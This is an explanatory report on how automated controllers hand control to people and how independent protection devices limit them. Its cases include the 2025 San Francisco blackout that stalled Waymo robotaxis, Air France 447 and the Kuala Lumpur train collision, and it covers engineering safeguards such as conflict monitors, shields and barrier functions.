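When an automatic controller cannot handle a situation, control usually passes to a person. This can fail in three ways. Too many devices may need help at once. The person may have too little time or information to act well. Or the manual mode may lack the automatic protection that normally catches mistakes, while someone out of practice is in charge.

### San Francisco, 2025

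On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark, and many driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road. A machine-learning system drives these cars, and remote staff only advise it.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says a car may also request confirmation of its decision from remote assistance, a precaution from the early days of the service. Normally these requests come from scattered cars for unrelated reasons, but the blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to send one. Requests piled up while the cars waited, some in the middle of junctions.

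Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

Some accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as a count of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, made the same mistake. At most 829 cars could have stalled, about twice each on average. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) correctly gives 1,593 as the number of stops.

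In the city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

The fire department recorded three cases in which a Waymo car got in its way. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other crews. At another fire, a car blocked a street even though the city had sent messages telling companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a stalled car and arrived 40 minutes late.

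Stalled cars also blocked public transport seven times. SFMTA cautions that the city did not design its records to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that most of the day's extra emergency calls were unrelated to the cars. It does not report whether the patient waiting for the ambulance was harmed. The delay was still a safety breach, because a city requires its ambulances to get through.

Waymo and SFMTA also differ on how many cars first responders moved. The 4 per cent of stops that needed retrieval come to about 64. KQED reports that Waymo knew of 62 retrievals by its own staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. SFMTA found at least four cases in which first responders moved a car, and thinks its count is too low because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports.

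Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The cars stopped taking new passengers, but many still had to drive through the same dark junctions to reach a parking place. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting effective help and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

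### The queue for help

A calculation with assumed rates, not Waymo's own, shows how such a queue can form. Suppose each of the 829 cars meets a dark junction every three minutes, for a total of 276 encounters a minute, and each of 70 staff needs one minute per request. If one encounter in ten prompts a request, 28 requests arrive each minute and the staff keep up. If one in three does, 92 arrive and the backlog grows by 22 a minute.

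The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With one request for every three encounters, a moving car sends a request every nine minutes on average. The staff can answer 70 requests a minute, which is enough for 630 moving cars (70 × 9). The other 199 cars are stopped at any moment, and each stop lasts about 2.8 minutes (199 ÷ 70).

| Encounters that prompt a request | Requests a minute at first | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Time each car is stopped |
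|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 27 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 3 | 92 | 199 | 2.8 minutes |
| All | 276 | 619 | 8.8 minutes |

When the number of requests roughly triples, about seven times as many cars stop, so a service can run smoothly for years and then jam within minutes.

KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number on duty worldwide at any time at about 70. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes nearly 300 people if each works 40 hours a week. The figure of 70 dates from 17 February 2026, so it may not hold for the night of the blackout. Those 70 also served 3,000 cars in several cities. If only 20 of them had been free for San Francisco, they could not have kept up with even one request in ten encounters, and about 229 cars would have been stopped for 11 minutes each.

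Waymo's count suggests that the real rate of encounters was much lower than assumed here. The 7,000 crossings it counted average about 32 a minute over the time between the first fire call at 2:18 p.m. and the suspension of service. Seventy people each answering one request a minute could have handled that even if every car had asked for help at every junction. But the requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than a minute, or most of the staff may have been busy with other cities.

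The queue of requests may also have been badly managed, according to Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, though he stressed that he was speculating. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that the industry often has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stopped in a line, advice to the fifth is useless until the first has moved, and by then the fifth may need to send another request.

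Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Waymo treats the length and location of the stops as confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

### Is a car stopped in traffic in a safe state?

The car industry calls a safe state a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 car must reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car is arguably only level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. He has spent four years pressing for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

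A car that cannot determine whether a junction is clear will usually do less harm by stopping than by driving into it. Stopping makes sense for one car on a quiet street, but five stalled cars are harder for other drivers to steer around, and an ambulance may not get past at all. It would often be better for the car to wait at the kerb before the junction, if it starts searching for a space before it reaches the front of the queue.

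California now requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report each "vehicle immobilization", defined as a stop in which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely. Under that definition, companies would not have to report the 96 per cent of San Francisco's long stops that ended when the car drove on.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

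The 7,000 successful crossings support Koopman's reading, but software and operations are hard to separate. How often a car asks for help is part of its design, and Waymo says it was still using a policy from its early deployment. Koopman himself argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. On 20 December they weren't, even though the cars were asking for help as designed.

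This is better evidence about learned systems than most of the accidents involving older automation. Requesting help in unfamiliar conditions is sensible for a learned driver, but cars running the same software are likely to need help in the same conditions, so their requests arrive together. The mass stoppage in Wuhan three months later put the same burden on people, whatever its technical cause.

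### Waymo's changes and the 30-second rule

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA. They would not say how many staff they had added or commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to their software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

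Fewer requests shorten the queue, but people also check fewer decisions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, and the public has no figures on that.

California had already passed a law in 2024 to deal with unanswered calls. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires driverless car companies to staff an emergency line so that a person picks up within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or have it move as the official directs. Police and firefighters must have access to the car's manual override if it has one. Officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

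The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the detailed rules on 28 April. The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

Answering the phone within 30 seconds should not be difficult. The city's 31 calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, so on average only half a call was in progress at any moment. Three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of them in time, unless many others were calling the same line.

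Moving the car is harder. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only one of Waymo's teams, the US-based Event Response Team, could move a stopped vehicle. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car at all. The 2024 law sets no deadline for clearing the road.

A newer law, SB 1246, partly fills this gap. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that companies will face penalties if a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes, and will need to have technicians nearby. The law does not take effect until 1 July 2028. The 30-minute limit is also generous, since one fire crew on the night of the blackout reached its fire in four minutes.

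On 11 July 2026, ten days after the answering rule took effect, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that first responders were still complaining about blocked routes and delays. A company can answer promptly and still leave a car in the way, so these complaints don't show that companies are breaking the 30-second rule, and checking compliance would require call records.

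### Too little time or information

A remote assistant may also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car did this even though every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Markey's office reasonably asks whether the cause was a slow connection or an assistant who did not know American traffic law, but it offers no evidence for either. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Even the longer delay means a round trip of only half a second, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels five metres. An assistant probably needs more than half a second to understand a picture of an unfamiliar street.

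The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that their attention fades within about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without practice.

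Someone who takes over also has to work out what is going on, which they would already know if they had been in control all along. Automation can make this harder by hiding a problem. A controller may compensate for a slowly worsening fault until the controller can no longer do so, then hand over a system that is already in trouble.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most training for its operators. For example, if a driverless metro has 200 attendants and twice a year one of them has to drive a failed train by hand, each attendant would do so about once a century.

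### Air France 447

The crash of an Air France Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009 closely fits Bainbridge's account. The plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it went down in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its automation did not use machine learning.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measured the aircraft's speed. The readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand, at night, near 35,000 feet. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to produce enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

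Crews on other flights had met the same fault as Air France Flight 447, a loss of reliable speed readings, and kept control, largely by not making big changes. The Flight 447 pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with this fault, and they never recognised the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the software rejected readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

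More time might not have saved the aircraft, because the pilots misunderstood what was happening. In a better handover, the display would have shown that the speed readings had failed and the stall protection was gone, along with a reminder to hold the wings level and keep a known pitch and engine power. Instead, the pilots got a series of separate messages and alarms and had to work out what had happened themselves.

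### Kuala Lumpur, 2021

On 24 May 2021, two trains collided head-on in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line after a staff member took manual control of one of them. More than 200 people were injured, dozens of them seriously. The line used conventional automation rather than AI.

According to the transport ministry's investigation, reported in Selangor Journal, each train had two onboard computers, and one of Train 40's failed at 6:26 p.m. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under automatic train operation (ATO), using the other computer. That computer failed at 8:13 p.m., and the train stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

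The control centre could no longer control Train 40, so it told the driver to take it manually to Dang Wangi, the nearest station where automatic train operation (ATO) could be restarted. He drove north instead of south. The minister said the driver had not done this on purpose and had too little information about which section of track he was on. Regular reports to the control centre should have revealed the mistake, but both the driver and the controller had skipped critical steps in the procedure.

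Meanwhile, the control centre was holding Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC. A manual reservation of the track protected Train 40 until it could return to automatic train operation (ATO). Someone then released Train 81 without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back in ATO, and Train 81 set off towards it.

In normal service, automatic train protection (ATP) would have braked both trains. On a line of this type, ATP depends on the onboard computers, so Train 40 lost both its protection and its automatic driving when both of its computers failed. Only the track reservation and the instructions between two people kept the trains apart. Either human mistake alone would probably have been harmless. If Train 40 had gone the right way, Train 81 would have been behind it, and if Train 81 had stayed at KLCC, a train going the wrong way at low speed would have had time to stop.

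MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* quotes the head of the investigation, Isham Ishak, as saying that there should have been a checklist. He added that because such failures are rare, everyone has to understand the procedure for driving by hand. Both points are sensible, but a checklist depends on the same people who skipped the procedure at the end of a stressful evening. The control software could also have blocked the release of Train 81 until Train 40 was reporting its position again or a second controller had confirmed where it was.

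After the first failure, Train 40 ran for 107 minutes on its only remaining computer. One more fault would mean driving the train by hand without protection. The staff could have used this warning time to agree on the direction of travel, the next station and who would release the track. Pilots similarly talk through what they will do if an engine fails before they take off.

### Usable overrides

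An override lets a person stop an automatic controller or replace its decisions. It is useful only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice that a traffic signal controller is behaving oddly, 30 to understand why, and 10 to switch to a fixed timetable. One minute is fast enough to deal with a growing queue of traffic, but too slow to stop a cascading power failure like Spain's, which took 27 seconds.

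The person also needs clear authority to act. On the night of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency officials could see the stalled cars but had no direct way to suspend the service, so the mayor contacted Waymo himself. Smith describes local officials as often among the best-informed and least empowered people in this field.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving such authority to people outside the company or department that runs a system. The proposal covers traffic signals, electricity supply and building controls, and has three levels:

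| Who may act | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| City official | A measure of fairness, access or service passes an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Lasting or widespread harm | 30 days |

Any resident could ask for a pause, and every use of the override would produce a public report. During a pause, the controller would switch to a fallback that engineers had already tested. For traffic signals, this is a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle.

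The evidence comes only from simulations with synthetic data. Across a grid of 16 junctions, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6.0 seconds to 54.2. In a simulated power shortage, before the override, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.6 times as much supply, relative to their demand, as other customers. With the override, they lost 0.7 times as much, and the total cut stayed the same.

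These results are better evidence about the fallbacks than about the right to override. The original signal controller was built to move traffic, so a timetable with regular walk signals would help pedestrians even if the city ran it all the time. The simulations also switched to the fallback automatically as soon as a measure passed its limit, so nobody had to notice a problem, call a meeting or argue about the evidence. If a civic board took two weeks to act, pedestrians would keep waiting a minute and a half to cross during that time. Mushkani acknowledges that the simulations are stylised and that real deployments would need calibration.

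The proposal's most useful requirement is to test the fallback in advance. An override that switches a controller off without putting anything in its place can be as dangerous as the fault. The time limits are useful too, because they prevent a temporary fix from becoming permanent. But if a pause ran out after four hours, the faulty controller could come back on in the middle of the night. A safer rule would keep the fallback running until someone confirms that the fault is gone.

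A taxi company could agree with the city beforehand on when to stop accepting rides, for example once cars have waited an average of more than two minutes for help over a ten-minute period. Staff would then not have to decide under pressure whether to give up an evening's income. The limit would have to be low enough to leave time for the cars to get off the road, since San Francisco's complaints peaked after the suspension.

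Some overrides also have to work without a network. Smith notes that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communication, no remote assistant could have reached the cars. A firefighter could still drive a car away by hand, provided the car unlocks its controls without a connection. That creates a security risk, because thieves could use the same feature.

People must also trust the warning that tells them to act. In Washington, staff were so used to thousands of false alarms a week that nobody stopped the trains when another alarm came. Regular practice helps with this and with the fading skills Bainbridge described. A metro could have each attendant drive a train by hand a few times a year, with ATP still on, and rehearse the loss of both onboard computers in a simulator. Manual driving would make trains slightly slower on those days.

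## Protection systems that limit what a controller can do

An override works only after a person has noticed the problem. When a danger develops in seconds, equipment has to act before a person can. The usual design rule is that a simple, independent device should enforce the safety limit, whatever the main controller commands.

Engineers can test a simple device far more thoroughly than a neural network or a large conventional program. If the device also has its own sensors, power supply and processor, a fault that causes the controller to err is less likely to disable the protection too. The device has to act directly on the equipment so that no later command can undo its action. The Therac-25 lacked circuits like this, although its manufacturer had included them in an older model.

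Suppose a controller makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 hours, and the protection system fails to block one such request in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous request from that controller gets through once in 10 million hours. In a city with 1,000 such controllers, this happens about once every 14 months. A city can therefore use a learned controller that nobody fully understands, provided the protection system meets a high safety integrity level (SIL).

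### The traffic-signal conflict monitor

Traffic signals have followed this rule for decades. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, a manual from an American manufacturer, describes a typical conflict monitor. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the green, yellow, red and walk lamps. It takes no account of what the controller meant to do.
2. It compares the lit lamps with a fixed table of the streams of traffic that may go together. On many monitors the table is a small circuit card, and a technician solders a wire link for each permitted pair. Any pair without a link counts as a conflict.
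3. If two conflicting streams have a go signal for long enough, the monitor cuts the current to a relay.
4. The relay's contacts disconnect the lamps from the controller and connect them to a separate flashing unit.

With 12 channels, one for each stream, the table has 66 pairs, and an engineer can check them all by hand in an afternoon. The relay needs current to keep the signals in normal operation, so the junction also switches to flashing if the monitor loses power.

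EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* (2017) states that the monitor never trips for a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds, always trips for one longer than 450, and typically trips at 350. The manufacturer attributes the 200-millisecond minimum to the National Electrical Manufacturers Association's TS 1 standard (NEMA, 1989). The short wait prevents trips from electrical noise or a brief overlap while the lamps change. In 450 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about six metres, and a driver waiting at the line has hardly begun to react.

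*Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, calls for traffic signals to flash red in every direction after a malfunction. Each driver then has to stop before crossing, which is slow but safer than a dark junction.

The monitor also checks each channel for two colours at once and for no light at all. Eberle Design allows a channel to stay dark for up to 700 milliseconds before the second check can trip the relay.

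Even such a simple device could miss a conflict. EDI describes a faulty switch that makes a green lamp flicker on for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. Drivers would see a green light, but no single flash lasts long enough to count as a conflict. The manufacturer added a test that combines repeated short pulses into one event.

Monitors can fail too, so technicians have to test them. Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) describes a roadside test in which a technician deliberately creates signal conflicts while a police officer directs traffic. It warns that a monitor may pass this test even if its voltage thresholds are wrong or it malfunctions in extreme temperatures, so finding those faults requires a test bench.

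The current version of the standard, NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), calls the device a malfunction management unit. It works the same way whether a timetable, a learned controller or a language model runs the signals. But its test for conflicting signals would not detect a controller that never gave pedestrians a walk signal.

### Braking distance as a limit

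Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces a limit that changes with speed. A train may proceed only while the distance to the obstacle exceeds

v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the guaranteed braking rate. For the earlier example of a train at 20 metres per second with braking of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of one second gives 20 + 200 = 220 metres.

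The same rule gives the highest safe speed for any distance d:

v = −b·t + √(b²t² + 2bd)

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 220 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 100 m | 13.2 m/s (47 km/h) |
| 50 m | 9.0 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 10 m | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) |

As long as the train stays below this curve, a learned controller can drive it however it likes.

The weak point is the assumed braking rate, b. If wet leaves halve the actual rate to 0.5 metres per second squared, a train that starts to brake 220 metres from an obstacle reaches it at 14 metres per second (51 km/h). If b were set to 0.5 from the start, the train would need 420 metres, and the line could carry fewer trains. The engineers have to choose a rate that the brakes will achieve nearly every day of the year.

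### Simplex: a trusted backup controller

A train can stop, but some equipment has to keep running. For such equipment, the Simplex arrangement pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers trust. Lui Sha developed it with colleagues in the 1990s and explained it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complicated controller normally runs the equipment while a small decision module monitors the equipment's state. If the equipment is about to reach a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the module switches control to the simple one.

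A protection module has to switch to the backup controller well before a safety limit is reached. Suppose a city limits waits to 120 seconds at a junction with learned signal control, and the backup is a fixed timetable that can take 80 seconds to reach every road and crossing. The module must switch once anyone has waited 40 seconds. At a busy junction that might happen in most cycles, so the learned controller would rarely control the signals, and a faster backup would help more than a better learned controller.

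Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, tested a related design at a simulated junction without signals. A learned controller set the acceleration of every car. Before each action took effect, a safety filter predicted the result and tried 757 possible sequences of later actions. If at least one avoided a collision, the filter allowed the action and stored the best sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it carried out the backup stored a moment earlier.

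For this to work indefinitely, each stored sequence has to end in a state the cars can safely stay in, such as standing still. The filter must therefore look further ahead than the time the cars need to stop. The fastest car, travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 6.7 seconds.

Park and colleagues ran 100 cases for each number of cars. The last column shows the number of cases in which the filter stepped in, minus the number of collisions.

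| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with it | Cases in which it stepped in | Of these, no collision would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

The filter prevented every collision, but with five cars most of its interventions were unnecessary. Park and colleagues do not report how much these delayed the cars. Having no collisions in 100 cases is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent, so their proof is stronger evidence, provided the filter's model of the cars is correct. The model was correct in the simulation because one system controlled all the cars, but it may not be at a real junction, where there are also cyclists and human drivers.

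The filter is also now a program that samples hundreds of possible futures, which is much harder to test than a simple table of 66 pairs.

### Shields

A shield removes forbidden actions from a controller's list before the controller chooses one. Suppose a traffic signal controller scores three phases 8, 6 and 5, but the phase that scored 8 is not allowed to follow the current one. The shield removes that phase, and the controller chooses the one that scored 6.

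*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested shields on simulated junctions with the rules that American signal programs follow. These rules set minimum green times and forbid many changes from one phase to another. The simulator ignored any forbidden request and kept the current phase, so no controller could break the rules even without a shield, and the shield instead affected travel time.

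At a junction in Tempe, Arizona, the average trip took about 143 seconds in the simulator used to train the signal controller. In a second simulator that enforced one set of rules, trips took 864 seconds longer with a controller trained without those rules, probably because it kept requesting forbidden signal phases while the same light stayed green. Retraining cut the increase to 21.5 seconds, and adding a shield cut it to 18.4. Much of the remaining increase probably came from differences between the simulators, since their trip times differed by 8 to 16 seconds even without the rules.

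This junction was an extreme case. Across all the tests, the phase rules were among the mildest problems that Al Rafi and colleagues studied, and the shield did not help everywhere. They also simulated only vehicles, so the results don't cover pedestrians. Still, a protection system that only refuses requests can leave a junction safe but nearly useless, so the controller needs information about which actions are available.

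Shields for power networks have to predict an action's effects. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. After a line failure, a learned controller kept a small simulated grid running for 50 of 200 steps on average. With the shield, the grid ran for 158 steps, but the most heavily loaded line still reached 1.14 times its limit, compared with 1.21 without the shield.

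The shield could not clear the overload because it replaced each rejected action with no action. If a line has already failed and its neighbours are too hot, doing nothing does not cool them. A second version, in which the learned part chose from a small set of broader actions, survived all 200 steps at 0.85 of the limit and needed the shield only once in four runs. The evidence is weak because Malik averaged only 20 runs, and the preprint still contains an instruction to insert the missing charts.

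### Barrier functions

A shield gives a yes or no to each action. A barrier function can make a smaller correction, because it measures how much safety margin is left. Call the margin h, with h = 0 at the limit. The rule is:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the margin the controller may use up in one step. If h starts positive and every step obeys the rule, it can never fall below zero. Among the actions that obey it, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed.

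For the train, the margin is the distance left over after allowing for braking:

h = d − v·t − v²/(2b)

When the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 300 metres from an obstacle, h = 300 − 220 = 80 metres. If it holds its speed for one second, it covers 20 metres and h falls by a quarter, to 60 metres. The learned controller might instead command an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

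| γ | Smallest h allowed after one second | Highest acceleration allowed | What the train does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 m | −0.57 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.25 | 60 m | 0 | Holds its speed |
| 0.5 | 40 m | +0.91 m/s² | Accelerates as asked |

A small γ makes the filter brake early and gently, which slows the journey. With a large γ, the filter does not intervene until the train is close to the limit, then brakes hard. Every setting is safe if the model is right, so the choice depends mainly on comfort, delay and how much the engineers trust their figures.

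*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used a barrier filter to keep a simulated car on the road. The learned driver was made deliberately poor by stopping its training early. It hit the edge of the road an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times in four traffic scenarios without the filter, and never with it. This is strong support for the method against a fixed, well-defined danger, but the result may not carry over to moving ones such as pedestrians.

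Barrier filters have had more mixed results on power networks. In *Power System CBFs* (2026), a filter removed a small voltage violation in one simulated case. In another, with demand rising, it cut the worst violation by a factor of about 5.6 but could not remove it, because the equipment had reached the limit of its permitted range. The paper calls this "collapse prevention".

The filter was also sometimes too slow. It had 20 milliseconds for each step and needed less on average, but it sometimes overran while the voltage was changing quickly, which is when a late correction does the most harm. A conflict monitor has no comparable problem, because its comparison takes about the same time regardless of traffic.

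### Filters compared with safety learned in training

Designers could instead try to train the controller to respect the limit, so that it needs no filter. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of tests for learned controllers in power systems, shows how this can disappoint. The controllers managed batteries, solar panels and flexible demand on a local network. The test then narrowed the permitted voltage to within 4 per cent of normal and counted the steps in each run that broke the limit:

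| Controller | Steps outside the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 8.73 |
| Learned, with the voltage limit as a training constraint | 7.94 |
| Conventional voltage rule | 5.97 |
| Learned, without the constraint | 4.91 |

The controller trained with a safety constraint did worse than the one trained without it. Even an uncontrolled network had almost no violations under the original limits, so the constraint probably had few violations to correct during training. A filter could be set to the new limit without retraining, but it would still need equipment strong enough to keep the voltage within that limit.

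A filter can also run during training. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), energy devices trained with a layer that corrected unsafe voltages earned more reward than similar devices trained without it. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which deducted points from the devices without the layer for every violation.

Studies differ on how much a filter reduces performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations and no loss of reward on simulated robot tasks when the filter checked each action by simulating what would follow. A filter that used less computation, by estimating the danger instead, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

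In some of the tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), controllers trained to meet a safety limit only on average earned more reward than the shielded controller, but they also broke the limit. The shielded controller broke it only early on, while its model of the equipment was still poor.

The controller trained behind the shield was still unsafe on its own when training ended. This makes sense, because if the shield blocks bad actions before they have consequences, training does little to discourage the controller from proposing them. A city that switched off the shield after a year without incidents would expose itself to those actions. It should instead count how often the shield intervenes. A rising count is an early sign that the streets have changed or that an update has made the controller worse.

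### Minimum light and default-on lamps

Street lamps can have the same protection at very little cost. At a pedestrian crossing, a small circuit in the lamp can enforce a minimum brightness from dusk to dawn, so that the controller can only make the lamp brighter than that.

Suppose a city has 10,000 lamps that each draw 100 watts at full light and 20 watts when dimmed, and 500 of them are at crossings. Dimming every lamp saves 800 kilowatts. A minimum of 50 watts at the crossings reduces that saving by 15 kilowatts, or less than 2 per cent. If the city requires full light on an occupied crossing and cannot reliably detect people, the minimum has to be 100 watts, which reduces the saving by 40 kilowatts, or 5 per cent. With either minimum, the safety of the crossing no longer depends on whether anyone chose the right penalty for the learned controller.

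Lamps should also turn fully on when they lose their control signal. Much lighting equipment already does this. In the common 0–10 volt system, which sets brightness by voltage, a broken control wire leaves the lamp at full brightness. DALI, a digital system, has a setting for how bright a lamp should be when the control line fails, and the default is full brightness.

A network connection needs a timer as well, because a lamp's control wire can still work when the server has stopped. For example, the server could send a heartbeat every five minutes, and a lamp that missed three in a row would switch to its own light sensor and stay at full brightness until morning. An unneeded night at full brightness uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours, about 24 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the timer can be short. Train brakes need a more careful balance between reacting quickly and avoiding false stops,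 because each false stop delays hundreds of people.

Setting a streetlight to turn on by default protects people when a command is lost. If a learned controller wrongly tells the lamp to dim and the command gets through, only the minimum brightness level protects the person below. Neither measure helps when the LEDs have failed or the street has no power.

### Wrong inputs and unreachable safe states

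A filter's protection depends on the accuracy of its measurements. If the ATP in the earlier example measures an obstacle as 30 metres further away than it is, the train starts to brake 190 metres from the obstacle instead of 220, and hits it at nearly 8 metres per second. Designers can subtract the largest error they expect from the measured distance, but an error like the one that hid the train in Washington is far larger than any sensible margin.

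This problem is harder in driverless taxis. If the driving software and the filter use the same learned vision system to locate pedestrians, one error affects both, so the filter needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

The filter also needs a model to predict what will happen next. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) points out that a shield for merging cars depends on accurate predictions of other drivers. Some designers instead allow for everything the other cars could physically do. In dense traffic, this may rule out every gap as unsafe, so the car waits at the end of the ramp.

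The system must also be able to reach a safe state. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), simulated air taxis with a safety filter broke safety rules only in training runs that began in an unsafe state. A filter can keep a system out of danger much more reliably than it can bring it back to safety. A power network hit by a sudden failure may start from an unsafe state.

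### Trips without need

Every protection system sometimes acts when nothing is wrong. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, each with a conflict monitor that trips falsely once every five years. The city would have about four false trips a week. A monitor of the type EDI describes stays in fault mode until someone resets it. At rush hour, a large junction on flashing red can back up traffic for several streets.

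A protection device is usually worth having despite its false trips, but staff who see many of them may widen the limit or bypass the device, and then the protection isn't there when they need it. Replacing the faulty part takes longer but leaves the protection in place.

### Norristown, 2025

A protection system can work as designed and still miss a danger it was not designed to cover. On 11 May 2025, a light rail car on a Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) line ran into the buffer at the end of the track in Norristown, near Philadelphia. According to the NTSB's *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority End-of-Track Collision* (2026), the car was travelling at 11 mph, and 12 of the 16 people on board were injured, two seriously. A person was driving, the train control was conventional, and no learned system was involved.

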